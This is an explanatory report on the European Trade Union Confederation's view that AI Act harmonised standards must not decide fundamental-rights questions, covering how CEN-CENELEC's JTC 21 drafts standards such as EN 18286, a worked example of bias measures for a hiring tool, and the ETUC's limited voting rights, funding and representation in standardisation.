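# The European Trade Union Confederation on AI Act standards and workers' representation in drafting them

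## How harmonised standards work under the AI Act and who writes them

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) represents national trade union confederations and European trade union federations in dealings with the institutions of the European Union. It holds that technical standards must not decide questions of fundamental rights. It takes part in the committee writing the standards for the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act and wants a stronger role there.

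The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Its strictest product requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include much of the software employers use to hire and manage people. The requirements are broad. Article 10, for instance, requires a provider (roughly, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) to examine its data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, but the Act contains no test method or threshold for this. EU product law usually leaves such details to harmonised standards, which are European standards that private organisations draft at the European Commission's request to support an EU law.

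For the AI Act, those organisations are CEN and CENELEC. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU. In June 2021 they set up a joint technical committee on AI, JTC 21, which drafts the standards.

### From request to draft

EN 18286, on quality management, is the only high-risk standard that has completed the whole process so far. (It was called prEN 18286 as a draft; the "pr" is dropped on publication.) It supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires every provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, a documented set of procedures for designing and testing the system, handling data, monitoring the product after sale and reporting serious incidents.

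The process starts with a standardisation request, a formal Commission decision asking for particular standards. The Commission issued the first one, C(2023)3215, in May 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed it. A revised request, C(2025) 3871, followed in June 2025 with a deadline of August 2025, which they also missed, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026. The Commission lists ten subjects for the standards, which correspond to the Act as follows.

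| Subject requested | AI Act article |
|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 |
| Governance and quality of datasets | 10 |
| Record keeping through logging | 12 |
| Transparency and information for users | 13 |
| Human oversight | 14 |
| Accuracy | 15 |
| Robustness | 15 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 |
| Quality management, including post-market monitoring | 17 and 72 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 |

An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed. The Commission asked for a new one because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system the Act requires.

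According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, JTC 21 approved the quality management project in October 2024. One of its five working groups wrote the text. Experts from industry, academia and civil society sit in these groups, usually joining through a national standards body. Commission officials attend as "European Counsellors". They check whether the text stays in line with the Act but do not draft it, and the Commission sees drafts before they go out for comment.

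### Enquiry and vote

Outsiders first get a formal say during public enquiry. Each national standards body runs the enquiry in its own country, and any person or organisation there may comment on the draft, whether or not they belong to the body, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The national bodies also vote on the draft.

The enquiry on prEN 18286 ran from October 2025 to January 2026, and the draft failed. The votes in favour fell short both by number of national members and when weighted by population. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the enquiry drew 1,288 comments. The project editor proposed an answer to each comment, and the working group set aside five days in London in early March for people who wanted an answer reconsidered.

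The revised text went through another review against the Act and then to the formal vote, in which the national standards bodies accept or reject the final draft. CEN and CENELEC had decided in October 2025 that, as an exceptional measure to save time, a draft could skip this vote after a positive enquiry. The vote closed on 11 June 2026 (CEN, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July and announced its publication at the end of that month.

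Neither the ETUC nor any other interest group votes at either stage. The ETUC can comment and argue, but it cannot stop a draft without persuading national bodies.

### Citation and the presumption of conformity

A published standard has no special legal effect until the Commission cites it, which means publishing a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Before citing a standard, the Commission checks that it accurately reflects the legal provisions it is meant to support. The Commission cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert.

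Once a standard is cited, a product that follows it benefits from a presumption of conformity, meaning that the law presumes it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. For example, a company selling software that ranks job applicants checks its own compliance under Article 43 of the Act, with no outside body involved. If an inspector later doubts that the software meets a requirement, and the company has followed a cited standard covering that requirement, the burden of disproving conformity falls on the public authority, according to the Commission. If the company has not followed such a standard, it has to make its own case from the general wording of the Act.

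Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, and a provider may show compliance by any other effective means. But the provider would then have to devise its own method, document it and defend it to an authority that already has the standard as a benchmark. Few small vendors will want to do that. For most hiring tools, the standards will therefore probably determine what the law requires in practice, which is why a trade union body would care about their wording.

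The presumption covers only what the standard covers, and each harmonised standard has an annex mapping its clauses to the Act. EN 18286 covers the provider's procedures, so following it gives a vendor no presumption that its software does not discriminate. There is also some doubt about how the presumption applies to EN 18286. The European Commission's 2025 request describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for the system itself, whereas EN 18286 deals with quality management, a duty on the provider under Article 17. European Parliament Research describes the presumption more broadly, as extending to the "corresponding requirements and obligations". An authority would probably hesitate to fault a company for relying on a standard that the Commission had assessed and cited, but the point is open to argument.

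### Why the Court treats the standards as EU law

The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016) that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, even though private associations write these standards and following them is voluntary.

The case began when James Elliott Construction sued Irish Asphalt over crushed rock it had bought to go under the floors of a building in Dublin. Pyrite in the rock had damaged the building. The contract dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such materials, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice had power to interpret the standard, which CEN had written.

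The Court said yes, reasoning that a standard implements the directive behind it because the standard's contents determine whether a product enjoys the presumption of conformity. It also relied on the Commission's control over the process. A private body writes the standard, but the Commission requests it, supervises the work, and gives the result legal effect by publishing the reference. Manufacturers could prove compliance in other ways, but this did not change the Court's answer because the cited standard still had legal effects.

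The judgment may trouble anyone worried about private rule-making because it confirms that CEN's texts carry public legal weight, but it also brings those texts under the jurisdiction of the EU's courts. The Court built on it in *Public.Resource.Org* in 2024, ruling that the public interest required the Commission to give access to harmonised standards it had refused to release. That ruling did not cover drafts. DIN, the German standards body, sells copies of the draft AI risk management standard from €173.40, according to its listing *AI Risk Management* (2026).

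In *James Elliott*, the Court also held that the presumption did not bind the Irish courts when they decided whether the rock met the quality that sales law required. By the same logic, a rejected applicant who sues an employer for discrimination would probably not lose merely because the hiring software followed a cited standard.

### Fundamental rights in the Act and the request

Product standards have traditionally dealt with hazards such as a machine crushing a hand. The articles of the AI Act that the standards are meant to support also cover risks to fundamental rights. Article 9 requires a provider to identify and reduce foreseeable risks "to health, safety or fundamental rights". Article 10 requires the provider to look for biases that could harm those rights or lead to discrimination, and Article 14 makes protecting those rights one purpose of human oversight.

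Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission may adopt common specifications, which are its own technical rules, in certain circumstances where no adequate standard is available. One of the listed grounds is that the harmonised standards "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns". The legislators therefore foresaw that a technical committee might handle fundamental rights badly, but they still let it draft the standards first.

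The 2023 version of the request required CEN and CENELEC to facilitate "appropriate representation and effective participation of relevant stakeholders", according to CEN-CENELEC's *First edition of the AI standardization ‘Inclusiveness’ Newsletter*. JTC 21 responded by setting up a task group on inclusiveness.

The enquiry draft of prEN 18286 contained a short introduction to fundamental rights, which referred to the EU Charter, and an annex on consulting interested parties, including the people a system affects. In that draft the annex was "informative", meaning it was guidance, not a requirement.

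### Two different Annex IIIs

Two provisions called Annex III matter to the ETUC, and they have nothing to do with each other.

Annex III of Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standardisation, sets the criteria for organisations that represent small firms, consumers, the environment or social interests in standard-setting. The ETUC meets the criteria for social interests, which is the basis for its place in JTC 21. Organisations of this kind are called Annex III organisations below.

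Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses, and point 4 covers employment. It includes systems for targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. It also covers systems for deciding on promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring and evaluating workers. A listed system is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but this exemption does not apply to systems that profile people.

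### Where the drafts stand, and when the rules apply

In October 2026, European Parliament Research counted one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems, EN 18286, and said the rest were still under development. Two of those drafts matter most for workplace systems.

The risk management draft, prEN 18228, supports Article 9. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and requires providers to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, according to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*. CEN issued it for enquiry in a version dated May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* gave the end of July as the closing date, although DIN listed a German comment period from 11 September to 11 November. The draft has not yet been published as a standard or cited.

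The bias draft, prEN 18283, is at an earlier stage. It supports the data rules in Article 10 and covers bias in datasets and bias caused by an algorithm's design. JTC 21 circulated a working draft for five weeks of comments in March 2026, and the ETUC contributed. JTC 21 planned to send a text to the Commission by 15 June for review ahead of public enquiry. The standard was still under development in October.

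The delays have already moved the law. The high-risk rules for the uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, adopted as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) on 8 July 2026, postponed them, and missing standards were among the reasons. It entered into force on 27 July, days before the old date. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring and worker management;
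- 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices (the Omnibus also took machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk rules).

EN 18286 took just under a year to go from the start of its enquiry to citation, including the failed vote. At that pace, the risk management standard would be cited around the middle of 2027, leaving vendors of hiring tools about half a year to adapt. The bias standard would have to enter enquiry by about the end of 2026 to be cited before the rules it supports begin to apply.

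## Why the ETUC says standards cannot decide fundamental-rights questions

The ETUC's view that standards must not decide questions of rights comes mostly from its papers on standardisation in general, where AI is one of several examples. It has written less about the AI Act's standards, and in milder terms.

### How the position developed

The ETUC sounded rather different in March 2022. According to CEN-CENELEC, Isabelle Schömann, then in charge of standardisation at the ETUC, told a hearing that European standards should incorporate the EU's democratic values along with green and social principles.

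In its March 2024 resolution *Trade unions and the world of standardisation*, the ETUC's executive committee asked for a "limit to standardisation" in Regulation 1025/2012, so that standards would not address social issues or fundamental rights. It objected that standards bodies had moved from products into subjects such as social responsibility, management systems and AI. The committee also restated that the ETUC opposes new standards on matters that belong in legislation or collective agreements, but that if the work goes ahead anyway, it takes part and tries to make the result "worker friendly". Its seat in JTC 21 is therefore consistent with its objection.

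Claes-Mikael Ståhl, the ETUC's deputy general secretary, made the case to a wider audience that April in Social Europe's *Democracy must set the standard* (2024), an article the ETUC sponsored. He criticised the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which was preparing standards on the use of AI, surveillance and automation at work. Ståhl argued that these are political matters for unions and employers to negotiate. But he said the AI Act "gets the order right", because legislators first balanced the interests and then specified where standards would apply, so quoting the article against the Act's harmonised standards misreads it. Still, one of the article's red lines is that standardisation must not be unrestricted once it affects the exercise of fundamental rights.

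The ETUC gives its reasons most fully in *Additional remarks to Questionnaire regarding regulation 1025/2012*, a September 2024 document about standards in general. It argues that market-driven, privately run bodies cannot set public values, especially in harmonised standards, which form part of EU law. It adds that a company can treat the cost of taking part in standardisation as an investment in its products, while for a union it is purely a cost.

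Employers agree with much of this. *Standardisation bodies must refrain from issuing social standards* (BusinessEurope, 2025) is a joint letter to the Commission from the ETUC and three employers' organisations. They asked that standards not cover anything that could fall within social dialogue, meaning negotiation and consultation between unions and employers, and named AI among the fields where standards bodies had overstepped.

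A month later, responding to the Commission's plans to revise Regulation 1025/2012, the ETUC (2025) wrote that workers' rights should be addressed through legislation or policy instruments, "not through harmonised standards". It added that better representation of unions and other groups would not justify putting social or ethical content into standards. This response was also about standards in general.

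In a 2026 note published by CEN-CENELEC, the ETUC called progress on the AI Act's risk management and quality management standards "a significant contribution" to implementing the Act. The risk management draft covers risks to fundamental rights, so this praise is hard to reconcile with the demand that standards not address fundamental rights at all. It fits better with a narrower and better claim, that standards may deal with risks to rights but must not determine what those rights require.

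### The argument

Applied to the AI Act, the ETUC's general papers give this argument:

1. Once the Commission cites a standard, the standard has legal effect.
2. Turning the Act's broad requirements into detailed rules involves choices about people's rights.
3. Private standards bodies have no democratic mandate to make those choices.
4. The choices therefore belong in legislation, social dialogue and collective bargaining.

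The claim about legal effect is the best-supported part of the argument, backed by both the presumption of conformity and the *James Elliott* judgment. In *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, Gornet and Maxwell (2024), of the engineering school Télécom Paris, add that hardly any manufacturer would take the commercial risk of ignoring a harmonised standard. The ETUC has made the same point less formally, calling such standards a "rulebook" in CEN-CENELEC's *ETUC contributes to EC consultation on the revision of the Standardization Regulation*.

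But the effect has limits, since a committee cannot make discrimination lawful. It can still influence which problems a vendor looks for before selling the product, which matters a good deal when nobody else checks.

### Where the choices about rights come in

EU product law is supposed to leave political choices to legislators. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, gives the example of boats. The legislation fixes the maximum noise level in decibels, so a standards committee only has to work out how to meet it. The AI Act has no equivalent limit. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the risks that remain after a provider has taken precautions must be "acceptable".

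David Filip, one of the standards experts Galvagna interviewed, explained that a committee can use engineering to work out how to reduce the number of workers killed by machinery, but not to determine how much intrusion on workers' privacy is acceptable to prevent an injury.

Gornet and Maxwell reach a similar conclusion about fairness. Researchers have proposed many mathematical definitions of it, some of which cannot hold at the same time. Gornet and Maxwell give the example of COMPAS, software used in the United States to predict whether offenders will reoffend. Journalists found that it penalised African Americans by one measure, while its maker showed that it was fair by another. A committee that wrote one of those measures into a standard would be choosing between them on everyone's behalf.

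One objection to the ETUC's position is that the Act calls for standards on risks to rights, so a risk management standard that ignored those risks would not serve its purpose.

This defeats the ETUC's demand in its strict form, at least for the AI Act. It weakens the narrower claim less, because the legislators never said how far the committee's task extends. The Artois University law professor Ho-Dac (2023) noted that both the proposed Act and the draft request linked standards to fundamental rights without explaining the link. But according to the ETUC, the Commission told CEN and CENELEC in January 2024 that harmonised standards should not repeat or interpret legal provisions. A committee that may not interpret the word "acceptable" can hardly set the level at which a risk to someone's rights becomes acceptable.

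Gornet and Maxwell propose that standards may define terms, describe ways to measure fairness and set out procedures for managing risk. Under their proposal, standards should not choose the definition of fairness for a particular use, set an acceptable level of unfairness, or decide how much accuracy to give up for a fairer result.

### A hiring tool as an example

Suppose a vendor tests a hiring tool on 100 men and 100 women, and the tool shortlists 30 of the men and 24 of the women. The gap in selection rates is six percentage points, and a woman's chance of being shortlisted is 0.8 times a man's.

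A bias standard can say a lot about how to produce and report those figures:

- **Measure.** It can require the vendor to report the difference and the ratio, calculated in the same way by every vendor.
- **Sample.** With 100 people in each group, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about one time in three, even if the tool treated men and women alike. With 1,000 in each group and the same shortlisting rates, the chance falls to about one in 400. The standard can therefore set a minimum sample or require a margin of error.
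- **Records.** It can require the vendor to keep the counts, the source of the test data, the version of the tool and a note of what the vendor changed after seeing the result.

All of this would help an inspector or a union, but even the choice of measure can hide a judgement. Suppose 50 of the men and 40 of the women were qualified for the job, and the tool shortlisted only qualified people.

| Measure | Men | Women |
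|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted, out of all applicants | 30 of 100 (30%) | 24 of 100 (24%) |
| Shortlisted, out of qualified applicants | 30 of 50 (60%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |

The gap disappears on the second measure. If the standard required only that measure, the vendor could truthfully report no difference between men and women. Requiring both measures would prevent this but would not settle which one matters.

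It also would not settle whether the gap is lawful. EU equality law forbids a neutral-looking criterion that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. If "qualified" meant ten unbroken years of experience, the criterion might exclude women who had taken parental leave. A court would ask whether the job needed those ten years. The answer depends on the job and the employer, which a vendor may not know when it tests its product before sale.

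A committee could try to avoid the problem by setting a fairness threshold, but Gornet and Maxwell object to such thresholds because they fix a tolerable amount of discrimination. US guidelines from 1978, for example, used a ratio of four-fifths as a rule of thumb, which this tool would just meet. Adopting that figure in a European standard would mean accepting that a woman's chance may be a fifth lower than a man's.

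The line between methods and thresholds is somewhat blurred. The bias draft, prEN 18283, contains requirements for mitigating bias as well as assessing it, so someone has to decide how large a gap calls for mitigation. The vendor makes that decision unless the standard specifies the gap, which would be a threshold of sorts.

### Whether private bodies have a mandate

The ETUC's evidence about standards bodies is mostly anecdotal, and it acknowledges having no statistics of its own. In its best example, the Dutch public health institute and product safety authority left a national committee on tobacco standards in 2018, where the industry held eight of the ten seats and had repeatedly outvoted them. The ETUC reports similar trouble for unions on committees on aircraft cabin air quality. These cases show what can happen when commercial and public interests conflict, but neither involves AI.

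The ETUC also cites ISO's guidance on social responsibility, published in 2010, to show that ordinary committees are unsuited to social subjects. To write it, ISO set aside its usual procedure and formed six stakeholder groups. But the example also suggests that a standards body can change its procedure when a subject requires it.

Defenders of the system can point to the Commission's control over it. In the *Public.Resource.Org* case, the Court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, even treated the Commission as the institution that adopts harmonised standards, with the standards bodies only preparing them. On that view, the democratic mandate comes from the Commission. Gornet and Maxwell are unconvinced, because neither the European Parliament nor the member states can veto a standard and the Commission lacks the staff to examine each one fully.

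The mandate for setting standards could be strengthened without barring standards from covering fundamental rights. In its September 2024 paper, the ETUC suggested that member states might take the final vote on harmonised standards. Alejandro Moledo del Río of the European Disability Forum wanted to transfer such standards from private bodies to an accountable one, according to *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026), the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) summary of a hearing held there.

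Many committee members don't want this power. Ansgar Koene, who represented the British standards body in JTC 21, told Galvagna that experts there "dance around" terms such as "appropriate level of accuracy" because they feel they have no right to define them. They preferred to write about procedures and documentation. Galvagna spoke to only a few experts, before the Commission issued its request. But the later risk management draft is consistent with their account, since it leaves the criteria for acceptable risk to the provider.

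### Who decides instead

Leaving those criteria to the provider creates the most serious difficulty for the ETUC. If neither the standard nor the law sets the threshold, the provider does, and with most hiring tools the provider also checks the result. Preventing private standards bodies from deciding a question about rights can therefore leave the decision to a single private company, which has even less of a mandate and a more direct interest in the answer.

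Galvagna calls this a regulatory gap, and hiring is one example. James Davenport, another British representative in JTC 21, pointed out that neither EU nor UK law says whether a shortlist should contain equal numbers of men and women or match the mix of applicants. If 200 men and 100 women apply for 54 places, an equal split gives 27 places to each sex, while a proportional one gives 36 to the men and 18 to the women. The programmer has to choose because, as Davenport said, a computer programme needs an answer.

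According to industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, the ETUC wants an EU directive on AI and algorithmic systems at work, including a right for workers to challenge and overturn automated decisions and mandatory union involvement. Until such a law exists, the ETUC can say who should decide fundamental-rights questions but cannot make them do so.

Collective bargaining can fill only part of the gap. A union can negotiate with an employer over whether to use a tool and what to do with its results, but the vendor may have built the tool long before, in another country, for hundreds of customers. Workplaces without a union may have no collective bargaining.

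The ETUC also accepts common specifications as a fallback when standards bodies fail to deliver, provided unions and others can take part, so that the rules address "societal and fundamental rights considerations". It objects to private bodies writing technical rules about rights, but evidently not to such rules in themselves.

Philippe Saint-Aubin, who represented the ETUC in JTC 21, made a more modest suggestion to Galvagna, which was to write social dialogue into international standards that affect workers. He reasoned that national unions want different things and that uniform rules could leave some workers worse off. Such a standard would require a company to consult workers' representatives but leave the outcome to the two sides. This seems the most workable way to keep the decision out of the committee without simply giving it to the vendor.

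*Enhancing employer participation in European standardisation* (2026), by the main German employers' association, BDA, asks that standards, including those requested under the AI Act, stay out of companies' human resources work. The ETUC wants the same limit, but hopes that laws and collective agreements will govern those matters instead. The employers' support deserves some caution, because without such rules management decides, and employers can accept that more easily than unions can.

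The ETUC has also won the backing of the EESC, an advisory body of employers, unions and other civil society groups. In *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, an opinion on standards in general, the committee insisted that standards must not regulate or interfere with workers' rights, working conditions or collective bargaining. It adopted the opinion in April 2026 by 184 votes with seven abstentions (EESC, 2026). The opinion is not binding, but the committee usefully proposes checking each standardisation request against fundamental rights before drafting begins. The Commission would then have to consider what it was delegating while it could still leave something out.

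Any general limit would now have to go into a new law. Adach (2026) reports in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* that the Commission proposed repealing and replacing Regulation 1025/2012 in October 2026.

### Machinery after the Digital Omnibus

The ETUC's most detailed recent argument about AI standards concerns safety at work. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift truck whose AI emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The AI Act was due to apply its high-risk requirements directly to such safety components. The Digital Omnibus removed machinery from that regime and required the Commission to add corresponding requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation.

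In the meantime, machinery makers may rely on standards written for the AI Act. Ståhl and Romani welcome the continuity but argue that standards "cannot create a protection that the legislation itself does not guarantee". They are right, because following a cited standard creates a presumption that a machine meets the AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation, and the Commission has not yet added those requirements. General machinery safety law still applies to the forklift, but until the Commission adds the AI requirements, a maker that ignores the AI standards breaches no AI-specific duty.

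The ETUC's claim about machine safety is separate from its claim about rights, and a reader could accept either one and reject the other. Ståhl's 2024 article called the safe operation of machines a cornerstone of standardisation, so the ETUC does not object to a committee writing tests for an emergency brake. It complains that the law behind those tests is missing. For hiring tools the law exists, and the ETUC worries about who fills in the details.

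The legislators' reasons in the Omnibus were that the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation might overlap and that AI-enabled machinery needed simpler rules suited to the sector. Ståhl and Romani reply that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication. Another recital of the Omnibus gives them some support. It describes the Act as complementing product laws "without duplicating them" and lists the provisions that let companies combine the two sets of checks.

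The ETUC's case is weaker on timing. Ståhl and Romani describe safeguards stuck in a "lay-by" until August 2028. But the new machinery requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, the same day the high-risk rules start for AI in other products such as medical devices. If machinery had stayed under the Act with those products, the forklift maker would still have had no binding high-risk duties before that date.

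The transfer does add two risks. First, the Commission could be late, or Parliament or the Council could object to its rules, and machinery would then have no AI-specific requirements at a time when medical devices did. Second, the Commission must provide protection "consistent" with the AI Act, which leaves it some discretion over the details.

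## What representation the ETUC has in JTC 21 and what it asks for

The ETUC can read JTC 21's drafts, comment on them and send experts to the groups that write them, but it cannot vote on the result. Using those rights effectively also takes money and expertise, and the ETUC has less of both than the large technology companies taking part.

### What the seat includes

CEN and CENELEC class the ETUC as a "partner organisation". Their rules on that status, in *The concept of Cooperation with European Organizations and other stakeholders* (2021), give Annex III organisations wide access but no vote at any level.

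| Part of representation | What the ETUC has |
|---|---|
| Access to drafts | JTC 21's working documents, which it must keep confidential |
| Comment | Comments in working groups, at public enquiry and at the formal vote, plus a separate "Opinion" |
| Vote | None |
| Money | EU grants averaging €366,000 a year for all its standardisation work |
| Expertise | The right to appoint experts to any working group, if it can find them |

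The ETUC is an observer in JTC 21, but its representatives sit as experts in the working groups. According to the internal regulations of CEN-CENELEC (2026), company specialists serve there in a personal capacity, so an ETUC expert can argue over the wording on roughly equal terms with them. But the ETUC has the extra burden of reaching a consensus among its own members on its technical input, which takes time.

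The Opinion is the closest thing the ETUC has to a vote. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Effective participation of Annex III Organizations in Standardization*, the ETUC can upload a form during the enquiry or the formal vote giving a favourable or unfavourable view of the draft, and the national bodies can read it while the ballot is open. The Opinion does not count towards the result, but the committee has to consider it afterwards. If a draft passes its enquiry and skips the formal vote, as CEN and CENELEC have allowed since October 2025, the ETUC loses its second chance to submit an Opinion.

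An organisation can have considerable influence without a vote. Small Business Standards (SBS), the Annex III organisation for small firms, has no vote either, but it convenes the working group for the risk management and quality management standards. The ETUC has no comparable post in the drafting, and its only leadership role is in the inclusiveness task group, which works on participation.

Annex III organisations like the ETUC can join any CEN or CENELEC working group automatically, but they have to ask for access to work led by international bodies such as ISO, as Niinistö and Aïssani (2024) told newly appointed committee officers in *Inclusiveness of the European Standardization System (ESS)*. This directly affects the AI Act. For example, an ISO-led project is producing the logging standard, which should partly support the Act's record-keeping rules. Those records could matter a great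 deal to a worker trying to find out why a system rejected them.

### Why national committees matter

Each country has a single delegation in JTC 21. The national standards body forms the country's position in a "mirror committee", a national group that follows JTC 21's work, and votes accordingly. CEN and CENELEC state in their partnership rules that a European partner's members still need to take part at national level, because that is where votes "are decided". A union that wants to change a vote therefore needs a seat on its country's mirror committee, or allies who have one.

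Few people on these committees seem to come from unions or similar groups. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, examined three national AI committees whose members are public. Its *Bias baked in* (2025) put civil society at 4% of the committee in France. In the United Kingdom, whose standards body still votes in CEN and CENELEC, it found two civil society members out of 89. Euronews (2025), citing the same research, put the corporate share at 56% in France, 50% in the United Kingdom and 58% in the Netherlands. None of these figures counts unions separately.

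National delegation also favours organisations with offices in many countries, because a multinational can join the standards body in every country where it has a branch. One unnamed expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced similar opinions at a meeting and turned out to have the same line manager. That is a single anecdote, but Camille Dornier, formerly of the European consumer organisation BEUC, described similar cases on the record.

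In principle the ETUC could do the same, since it has affiliates across Europe. But each affiliate would need someone with the time and knowledge to follow the drafts, and many would get little help with taking part. Small Business Standards' *Annexes survey results* (2024) reports that eight of the 14 member states that answered had no office or contact person to help small firms, unions and similar groups take part in national standardisation. The question covered standards in general, and nearly half the EU's member states are missing from the results.

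### What the ETUC has done

Most of the ETUC's visible work in JTC 21 has been about who takes part, not what the standards require.

The inclusiveness task group began in January 2023 as a joint initiative of the ETUC and SBS. CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization* (2024) links the group to the duty to facilitate stakeholders' participation, but JTC 21 created it four months before the Commission issued its first standardisation request, so the ETUC and SBS deserve some of the credit. An ETUC representative has chaired the group from the start. In 2025, Cezara Popovici of ANEC, the consumers' Annex III organisation, became co-chair alongside the ETUC's Philippe Saint-Aubin. The group meets monthly, and its attendees include Commission officials and a few industry representatives.

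Its main product is a newsletter on AI standardisation, for which the ETUC provides the secretariat. CEN and CENELEC reported that it had about 500 subscribers in 2025. The task group reviews the contents, and each issue carries a notice that it does not represent the official position of the bodies it quotes. Readers can therefore use the newsletter to follow the drafts, but it is a poor guide to what the ETUC wants from them.

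The task group has also tried to involve outsiders in the risk management work. It and the AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, held a webinar in February 2025 that drew more than 350 people, according to the ETUC. At an invitation-only online workshop on 22 April, the editors of the risk management draft presented its structure to selected civil society groups and heard their views. The ETUC's standardisation newsletter describes the workshop, but not what the groups said or whether the editors changed anything (ETUC, 2025).

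The ETUC has also commented on the drafts itself. In June 2025 the risk management and quality management drafts went to an internal ballot in JTC 21. The ETUC's AI standardisation task force met on 13 June to review both and sent consolidated comments to the working group, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. In spring 2026 the ETUC responded to the working draft on bias with proposals "adding guidance for mitigating biases", CEN-CENELEC reported.

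The contents of the June 2025 comments are not public, and neither is the wording of the 2026 proposals or whether JTC 21 accepted any of them. CEN and CENELEC's rules keep working documents within the participating bodies, so outsiders cannot tell whether the ETUC's seat has changed any clause of a standard. The rules also make it harder for the ETUC to persuade affiliates to spend time on standards, because it can show them little of what they would get in return.

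The 2026 proposals on bias are for guidance, which is normally optional in a standard. If JTC 21 accepted them as they are, a vendor of hiring software could ignore the guidance and still claim to follow the standard. Turning the guidance into requirements would protect workers more, but it would also bring the committee closer to deciding how much bias is acceptable, which the ETUC does not want it to do.

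### Money and time

The EU pays for part of the work of all four Annex III organisations. The European Commission gave these annual averages in 2025, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

| Organisation | Interest represented | Average EU grant per year |
|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small firms | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 |
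| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

These grants cover all standardisation work, not just AI. The ETUC receives roughly a quarter of what ANEC does, and its grant also has to cover machinery, protective equipment and human resource management, among other subjects. The SBS figure is for action grants, which fund particular projects, while the others are operating grants.

The difference may affect participation in JTC 21. According to the Commission, ANEC has experts in all of the working groups, while the ETUC is active in "several". But the grant does not fully explain how active each organisation is. ECOS receives more than twice as much as the ETUC and appears mainly to monitor the AI work, presumably because it has other priorities. ANEC also has money from a private foundation fund for an AI task force, which in 2025 was training nine consumer representatives from eight countries to join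 their national mirror committees. The ETUC would benefit from something similar.

The Commission says, based on its own evaluation, that EU funding covers most of the Annex III organisations' costs. In the same reply, it lists the length of the process and the cost of taking part among the organisations' main difficulties. Both statements could be true if the organisations only take on as much work as their grants pay for.

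Time is probably the bigger constraint. Natalia Giorgi of the ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that compiling everyone's feedback and taking an active part in meetings is a full-time job. An expert from another non-profit organisation needed nine months to get access to documents. JTC 21 seems to recognise the strain, as in March 2025 it published a health and safety paper with tips for experts on managing stress from heavy workloads.

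The push to finish the standards faster may make this worse. The ETUC reported that in October 2025 the CEN and CENELEC technical boards asked JTC 21 to form small groups of "already active" experts to draft six of the most delayed standards. The working groups would then receive the texts for information and final comments. Some experts objected, and the JTC 21 chair drew up an implementation plan to address their concerns. Small groups can write faster, but people who cannot attend every meeting are the least likely to be included in them.

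### Two counts of who sits in JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so outsiders cannot check how well different interests are represented. Two attempts to count the members appear to contradict each other.

Corporate Europe Observatory found 143 people described, by themselves or others, as involved in JTC 21. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

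The inclusiveness task group sent JTC 21's participants a questionnaire two months later. The Commission told the Ombudsman that the results showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. In January 2025, the Commission had acknowledged in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry "still represents the majority of participants", though it had no official figures then.

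| | Task group survey | Corporate Europe Observatory |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 14 to 31 March 2025 | Published January 2025 |
| Method | Questionnaire on nationality, gender and interest represented | Online searches, mainly of LinkedIn |
| People counted | 146 of 195 eligible | 143 (the Commission put the total at over 200) |
| Headline result | Over half from civil society, public authorities, academia or independent | 55% from companies or consultancies |

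Both samples have gaps. The ETUC's newsletter warned that the survey's representativeness "cannot be fully guaranteed", and the quarter who did not answer could change the result. If 74 of the 146 respondents, a bare majority, came from outside industry and all 49 non-respondents worked in industry, the real share from outside industry would be only 38%. That is an extreme case, but it shows that "more than half" of respondents could be well under half of the whole group. People who care about inclusiveness may also have been more likely to answer a questionnaire about it.

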